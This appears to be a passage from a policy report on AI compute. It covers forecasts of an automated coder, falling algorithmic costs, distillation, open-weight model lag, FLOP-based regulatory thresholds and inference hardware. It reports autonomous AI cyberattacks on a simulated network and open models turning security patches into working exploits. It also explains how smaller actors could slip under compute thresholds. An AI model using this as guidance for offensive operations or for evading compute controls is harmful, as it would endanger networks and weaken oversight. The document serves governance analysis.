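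Estimates of the required horizon are also unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change brings his forecast forward by about six months. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four months for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. These changes and other new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

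Thomas Kwa of METR raised the same problem in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He pointed out that changing only the factor by which each doubling gets easier or harder could move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considered time horizon too poorly defined to determine that factor, and suggested anchoring forecasts to how much AI already speeds up work.

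### Coding uplift and revenue

The project has since adopted this suggestion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track the gain, which is uplift minus 1, and assume that it grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's median figures, the calculation is:

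- Gain today: 2 − 1 = 1
- Gain at the Automated Coder: 20 − 1 = 19
- Doublings needed: log2(19) ≈ 4.2
- Time at five months per doubling: about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028

The update also gives alternatives for each input. The full model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while the low end of a METR study was 1.04. The survey trend suggests that the gain doubles every three and a half months.

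| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The milestone's exact level matters little, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. This is the method's main advantage over time horizon, where plausible requirements range from a month to a century. The present uplift matters more, and nobody has measured it well. METR's study probably understated it, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The survey trend rests on two points seven months apart, an uplift of 1.25 and one of 4. They are not directly comparable,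 because the first is the median answer from a group of heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) calculated that producing eight times as much code would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight) if coding took half their time and AI helped with nothing else. The gain would be smaller if extra code were of little use without more of the other work.

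In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Present uplift and its doubling time fix the curve, and the authors read off the effective compute at which AI alone could replace the human coders. Automation also speeds up further progress, so the doublings get shorter as the milestone approaches. After weighing every method and other evidence, the three authors gave these dates, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development:

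| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Keeping Kokotajlo's other two inputs, the simple calculation would match Halstead's median if the gain doubled about every seven months, and Lifland's median if it doubled every nine or ten months.

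The August update also tried using revenue to estimate the ECI score an Automated Coder would need. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster can guess the revenue that would accompany an Automated Coder and convert it into an ECI score. A guess of a hundred times today's revenue, for example, would mean models need 30 more points. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers, neither of which measures coding ability.

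All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to each method and all three rely on the same projections of effective compute. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, apart from Lifland, who saw the simple uplift model's results first.

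### METR's simpler model

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out time horizon altogether. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half/E)^v)

E is effective compute, E_half is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as models improve. Kwa assumes that people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't do, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do. Researchers work twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times as fast when it can do 99% of them.

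A second equation describes how methods improve:

rate of improvement = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and S is the efficiency of current methods. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. With a higher β, further improvements become harder to find sooner. Better methods raise effective compute, which raises f and frees people to work on the remaining tasks.

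Kwa assumed that methods would initially improve fivefold a year and compute would grow 2.6-fold a year, with compute growth slowing after 2029. The median simulation passed 99% automation in 2032. Several of his assumptions were deliberately cautious, including that AI never automates all of the work. He described the inputs as educated guesses and said the whole project took about 15 hours. Testing the model on the past would be difficult, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

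The two equations for f and uplift combine into a simple result:

uplift − 1 = (E/E_half)^v

This is the same steady growth that Kokotajlo assumed, but with effective compute in place of time. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold each year (5 × 2.6). Across his range for v, the gain then doubles every 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. Raising uplift from 2 to 20 takes about 80 times as much effective compute at the fast end and about 240,000 times as much at the slow end, so a roughly threefold difference in doubling time changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 3,000. The comparison with Kokotajlo is imperfect because Kwa's uplift covers all research labour and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, which AI may speed up sooner.

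### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in developers' compute would affect time horizons. It assumes that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that methods improve only as fast as developers can run experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement of methods. Halving the growth rate of compute in the model also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

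They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use much the same methods. Time horizon rose fairly steadily as training compute increased about 10,000-fold. Their fitted slope of 0.454 implies that, with methods held fixed, a tenfold longer horizon takes about 160 times the training compute (10^(1/0.454)). The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

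The team then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability was then projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. Longer horizons were delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Allowing for the flattening lengthened the delays further.

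Their model assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving methods without more compute. Adding human researchers as a separate input changed the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Recent history is a stronger objection. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute costs, probably because developers had found that reinforcement learning could add a lot of capability for a small share of the training budget. The same analysis forecast that this effect would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the budget.

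### From effective compute to FLOP

These methods give a date and a multiple of today's effective compute. To turn the multiple into FLOP, a forecaster also needs the training compute of a current model and the rate at which methods will improve before the milestone. Kokotajlo's 21 months, Kwa's starting growth rates and the outside estimate for Claude Mythos Preview give one example:

- Growth in effective compute over 21 months: 13^1.77 ≈ 94-fold
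- Requirement with 2026 methods: 94 × 1.3 × 10^27 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP
- Improvement in methods over 21 months: 5^1.77 ≈ 17-fold
- Training compute needed in May 2028: 1.2 × 10^29 ÷ 17 ≈ 7 × 10^27 FLOP

The estimate is about five times the one for Mythos because training compute is assumed to grow by that factor over the period. It is the size of the training run a leading developer would be doing when the milestone arrives, but a smaller run might be enough. It excludes the compute for research and for running the coders.

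An error in the Mythos estimate would change the result in proportion, but an error in the rate at which methods improve could change it far more. Whitfill and colleagues' data imply that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If the requirement is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2026 methods, the training compute needed in May 2028 could be anywhere from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP across that interval.

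## How fast does the requirement fall as methods improve?

How fast methods improve matters for existing capabilities as well as future ones. It determines how soon a company with a tenth or a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power could train a model as capable as Astra.

### Measuring the improvement

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute an older and a newer method need to reach the same performance. If a 2023 method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a given score and a 2025 method needs 10^24, the requirement has fallen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year (the square root of ten).

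The cleanest comparison would be to train models with both old and new methods, but this is expensive at realistic sizes, so most estimates rely on models that companies have already released. One approach is to choose a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. This leaves only a few models per line, often from different companies. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. That gap mostly shows that OpenAI used its compute better than xAI did. Treating it as one month of progress would imply that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

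The alternative is to fit a single formula relating capability, compute and release date, using data from all the models together. This can involve assuming that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, as Anson Ho did in his own work. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

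### From threefold to tenfold a year

The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and co-authors analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures from 2025: a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models.

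Several later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues, who created the Epoch Capabilities Index, got sixfold, tenfold or twentyfold a year from much the same data, depending on the analysis. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fitted lines to models at each level of a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. His weighted average across levels was about sixtyfold a year, which means the requirement halves about every two months, and his median was 16-fold.

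*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models to separate the gains that all developers shared from each company's own advantage. The shared gains came to 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
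| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | About 3-fold | About 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher's overall judgement, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Gains shared by all developers | About 3.5-fold | Not stated |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

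The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, so it missed the gains from training models to reason. Estimates also vary by test. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the compute needed for a fixed score fell about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on general tests and more than tenfold on mathematics and coding. Developers have worked hard on those two skills, and some of the gain may come from tuning models to the tests. Because cyber capability depends heavily on coding, its compute requirement may still fall faster than the general figures suggest.

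### Where the gains come from

Part of the measured progress may be a by-product of larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Even including the change of network design, the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

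The change of design became more valuable as models grew. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, replaced it. In the team's experiments an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the results look like this:

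- LSTM to Transformer: 352-fold
- Better balance between model size and data: 3.7-fold
- Both together: 352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300-fold
- All the improvements studied: 3,360-fold

The two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues found less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. This suggests that a developer that never increased its budget would have gained far less than the headline rates imply.

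The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 were extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reason for the pattern, which is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because their companies were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

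Better data is the other main possible explanation for these efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the newer model's design could explain such a gap. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they cared about. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

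Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fell about 50-fold in roughly two years, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Gundlach's experiments varied the network and the training procedure, so they would miss most of what small models gained from better data or from copying larger models. This may explain why Gundlach's result differs from what happened to small models in practice.

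### A capability first reached at 10^27 FLOP

Suppose that a developer first reaches a dangerous capability with 10^27 FLOP, close to the outside estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

FLOP needed = 10^27 / g^t

The table also gives the number of H100s that could do the training in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Years later | Threefold a year | H100s | Tenfold a year | H100s |
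|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 96,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 10^24 | 290 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 10^22 | 3 |

After one year the two rates give similar answers, but after five they differ by a factor of about 400. The five-year figure at tenfold a year is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a recent pace continues long after the easiest savings have been made. A comparison of two OpenAI models released about five years apart supports a slower rate. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scored much better on a general exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

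The calculation also assumes that other developers learn the new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies can keep innovations and data secret, which would make the requirement fall more slowly for everyone else. It would still fall as long as some progress spreads through the field.

### What a small developer gains

Better methods also help large developers, so a small developer remains at a disadvantage. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used. A small developer that has a tenth of the leaders' compute and relies on general progress alone can expect to follow them by one year if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, or by 2.1 years if it falls threefold a year.

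Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, can shorten the delay. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance on language tests and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which somebody else has usually trained already.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A fivefold saving would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to twofold. The remaining delay would be about four months if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, or eight months if they fall threefold, similar to the delays analysts observe.

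The savings are larger for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models, the results varied by subject:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

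The smallest model kept most of the teacher's mathematics score but less than half of its science score. Distilled models are often weak at recalling facts, so a capability that depends on broad biological knowledge may be harder to compress than one that depends on a single practised skill.

Collecting enough outputs isn't difficult. Around 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But distillation requires access to a model that already has the capability. A company can withhold its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous questions also keep those answers out of a competitor's training data. Neither measure helps once a model with the capability has open weights, which anyone can download. Developers also still need to do their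 own reinforcement learning to produce a strong reasoning model, because a model has to learn partly from its own mistakes.

### How far behind are open and small models?

Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag on its capabilities index at three months in October 2025 and at four months, or eight index points, for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete.

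The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind on December 1.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat wider in long exercises on simulated networks than in tests of narrow skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

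Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 lag behind the best models by 6 to 12 months. Training these small models takes far more computing power than one such GPU provides, and often uses a larger model as a teacher.

These lags may be underestimates. Small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI warns, so they may do worse at unfamiliar work. The comparisons also start from a closed model's public release, although its developer may have had the capability privately for months.

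But some evidence comes from practical attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws as Astra did, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but it is still a serious capability in a model that anyone can download.

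### What happens to fixed compute thresholds

A legal threshold set in FLOP stays fixed while the compute needed for the capability that prompted it falls. In the example above, the requirement would fall from 10^27 FLOP to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 4.2 years if methods became three times as efficient each year, and in two years if they became ten times as efficient each year.

On general ability, a newer model has already outscored an older one that used far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. It scores 148 on the capabilities index. Claude Opus 4 scores 143 and used about 26 times as much compute by the central estimate. Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, eight months before Kimi K2.5 came out. The index doesn't measure help with biological weapons,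 so Kimi K2.5 may be less dangerous than Opus 4, but a filter based on FLOP would select only Opus 4 for examination.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer GPU were ever enough, controlling compute would probably stop working altogether.

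A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more computing power in their training runs. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI based its projection on investment in the largest training run. The figures are running totals, with 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning and low and high scenarios for Epoch AI.

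| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | No figure given |
| 2029 | No forecast | No forecast | Over 200 (60 to 500) |

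Actual counts were close to the forecast at first. Kumar and Manning forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data contained 24. By April 2025 there were about 30, including two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months, and at that pace the count would by September 2025 have passed the forecast of 45.

The comparison for 2026 is much rougher because the leading companies disclose too little for a reliable count. Kumar and Manning expected two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year, with a range of zero to five. The outside estimates for Mythos and Astra are consistent with that, though Astra's range starts below 10^27. Both projections cover only notable models, and Epoch AI warns that the true number of models could be four or more times higher for thresholds far below the largest training runs.

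To keep the number of models covered manageable, a regulator could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run. This threshold would cover new capabilities that first appear in the largest models, but it would soon miss older capabilities in models trained with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the compute needed for a known dangerous capability also fell threefold a year, the gap between that requirement and the threshold would grow 15-fold every year.

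## How much compute does it take to run a dangerous system?

Limits on training compute apply only until a model exists. After that, anyone with a copy of its parameters needs only enough hardware to run it, and the developer's customers need no special hardware. The amount of hardware needed to run it depends on the model's size, how fast it has to work and how many copies run at once.

### Why memory often matters more than arithmetic

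A model needs about two FLOP per active parameter to process a token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, that stores each parameter in one byte and runs on two H100s:

- Arithmetic per token: 2 × 10^11 FLOP
- Combined speed at 8-bit precision: 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- Most tokens per second the arithmetic allows: 20,000
- Size of the parameters: 100 gigabytes
- Combined speed of reading from memory: 7.2 terabytes per second
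- Most tokens per second the memory allows, with one user: 72

To generate each token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory, and they can't start the next token until they finish the current one. With a single user, they therefore spend more than 99% of their time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waiting by serving many users in one batch, so each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch.

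Memory size limits how far batching can go. For each user, the chips keep a cache of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. The model also takes up memory, including the parts that are inactive for a given token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, but an operator has to store all 671 billion, which takes at least nine standard H100s at one byte per parameter. Those chips must exchange data for every token, so the links between them can also slow the model down. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), the speed of reading a prompt instead depends mostly on arithmetic, because the model can process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel.

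Operators also have to choose between fast copies and many copies. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a November 2026 test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 per request. With five requests, it produced 161 tokens per second per request, but only 804 in total. Making each copy five times as fast cut total output by a factor of 61.

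FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many copies of an AI system a chip can run, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both and uses the GB300, one of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, as its unit. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with chip sales and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Counts in H100-equivalents, which track arithmetic speed, can therefore understate growth in the number of agents that existing chips can run.

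### How many copies a cluster can run

The best starting point is a measured speed for a large model whose parameters are public. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a collection of test results from the chip research firm, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In a July 2026 snapshot, each Nvidia B200 (a Blackwell chip) produced 255 tokens per second when every user received 75 per second. One chip could therefore support 3.4 copies. For a cluster of 100,000 such chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train Astra, the calculation is:

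- Total output: 100,000 × 255 = 25.5 million tokens per second
- Copies at 75 tokens per second: 25.5 million ÷ 75 = 340,000
- If a frontier model needs five times as much hardware per token: 68,000
- If long documents and task histories cut that to a third: about 23,000

The factors of five and three are assumptions. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, and the SemiAnalysis test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, while an agent may work with hundreds of thousands. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which the chips could reuse more than 95% of the text from their cache. Reuse saves arithmetic, but the cache still takes up memory that could have been used to run other copies.

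Running each copy faster also reduces how many the cluster can run. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a B200's total output fell to 117 tokens per second, so the same cluster would run 117,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of 340,000. The newer B300 produced 193 tokens per second at the same speed per user.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar estimate in April 2025 for the scenario *AI 2027*. No suitable measurements existed, so Dean worked from memory. He imagined a specialised chip of 2027 with the arithmetic of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes of memory and a reading speed of 720 terabytes per second. The model had 10 trillion parameters and took up 5 terabytes. After setting aside some memory for other purposes, he had 11 terabytes left for the caches, or 25 gigabytes for each of 440 copies. He then considered two ways of using 1,000 of these chips:

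| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read for each round of tokens | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total tokens per second | 20 million | 1.4 million |

Between these extremes, Dean forecast that the leading company would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027. This would take as much computing power as 400,000 H100s provide, about 6% of the company's total. For the end of 2027, he forecast 600,000 copies in his table but about a million in his summary.

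The measured speeds suggest that Dean's forecast was optimistic for ordinary chips. 400,000 H100s have the same arithmetic capacity as 160,000 B200s, which could run 544,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 75 tokens per second each, or 41 million tokens per second in total. Dean forecast 69 million for a much larger model. With the same allowances for size and context as before, the number of copies drops to about 36,000. Dean's forecast depends on the specialised chips, which he expected AI to help design.

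### What one simulated attack cost

Running a single copy of a model takes little compute, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured what one can do in a cyberattack. With help from a security firm and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

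*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from the released version. The network had automated protection but no defenders watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was smaller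 than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer weak points.

AISI still regards the result as a lower limit on what the models can do, because they might achieve more with a larger budget, better software around them or a skilled human partner. The test doesn't show that the models could stay hidden in a live network or do lasting damage there.

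The price of a run gives a rough idea of the hardware behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. Dean put the full cost of owning a B200 at $50,000, or about $1.40 an hour over four years of constant use. If OpenAI's price covers its costs, the run used the equivalent of at most about eight B200s running the whole time.

Someone running a stolen copy would need enough chips to hold the whole model. If Astra had 5 trillion parameters and each took up half a byte, the model would need 2.5 terabytes of memory, or 14 B200s. The chips would draw about 31 kilowatts, at about 2.2 kilowatts each. They could run several attacks at once, because the attacks would share one set of parameters, which takes up most of the memory.

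A run uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training does. If 500 billion of those parameters were active, 73.1 million tokens would take at most 7 × 10^19 FLOP, about one eight-millionth of the low estimate for Astra's training. The true figure is probably lower, because an agent's token count usually includes text it has already processed and can reuse from the cache.

Prices are also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) put the fall at 13-fold a year over five years. After a year at these rates, a $168 attack would cost between $13 and $34. The amount of hardware it requires would fall more slowly, because part of the price drop comes from competition between sellers and cheaper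 chips.

### How capability grows with the token budget

Testers normally stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines the effect of raising that limit. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On public software benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

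Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI's round figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than task time does, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. A low token budget still rules out the longest tasks first. An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

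The best models also look more capable with a larger token budget. Their 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. AISI had estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months when the budget stays at 2.5 million. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equals about 13 months of progress (2.8 doublings). For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of additional tokens.

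A company's finding that a model falls short of a threshold is therefore less reassuring if its testers used a small budget. According to a METR (2026) note on measuring ability, testers can report a single number when more spending barely changes the score, but they need a measure that includes the spending when it raises the score substantially.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

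Since a larger token budget can do the work of a better model, a developer that can't afford more training may be able to buy some of the missing ability with inference. An agent can use the tokens for one long attempt, in which it checks its work and corrects mistakes, or for many separate attempts. If each separate attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

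1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, it needs about 30,000 attempts to reach a 95% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts help only if someone, or the agent itself, can recognise a success.

In AISI's results, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. With 20 times the tokens, it overtook the two-hour horizon that the leading models had at 2.5 million, but it remained far behind their 14 hours at 50 million.

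In the leading models, 20 times as much inference compute lengthened the horizon sevenfold. By the slope that Whitfill and colleagues fitted to the Llama and Qwen models, the same gain through training alone would take about 70 times the training compute. Their slope comes from older models and mostly from estimated horizons on software tasks, so the true figure could be very different.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer can choose between two models that perform a task equally well:

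| | Larger training run | Smaller training run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Inference compute per task | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Total for 100 tasks | 10^27 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Total for 1 million tasks | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^28 FLOP |

The smaller training run takes less compute in total for fewer than about 91,000 tasks. A company with millions of customers would therefore choose the larger run, while an attacker with a handful of targets would choose the smaller one. A developer whose own products need large training runs may therefore overestimate how much training a dangerous project needs.

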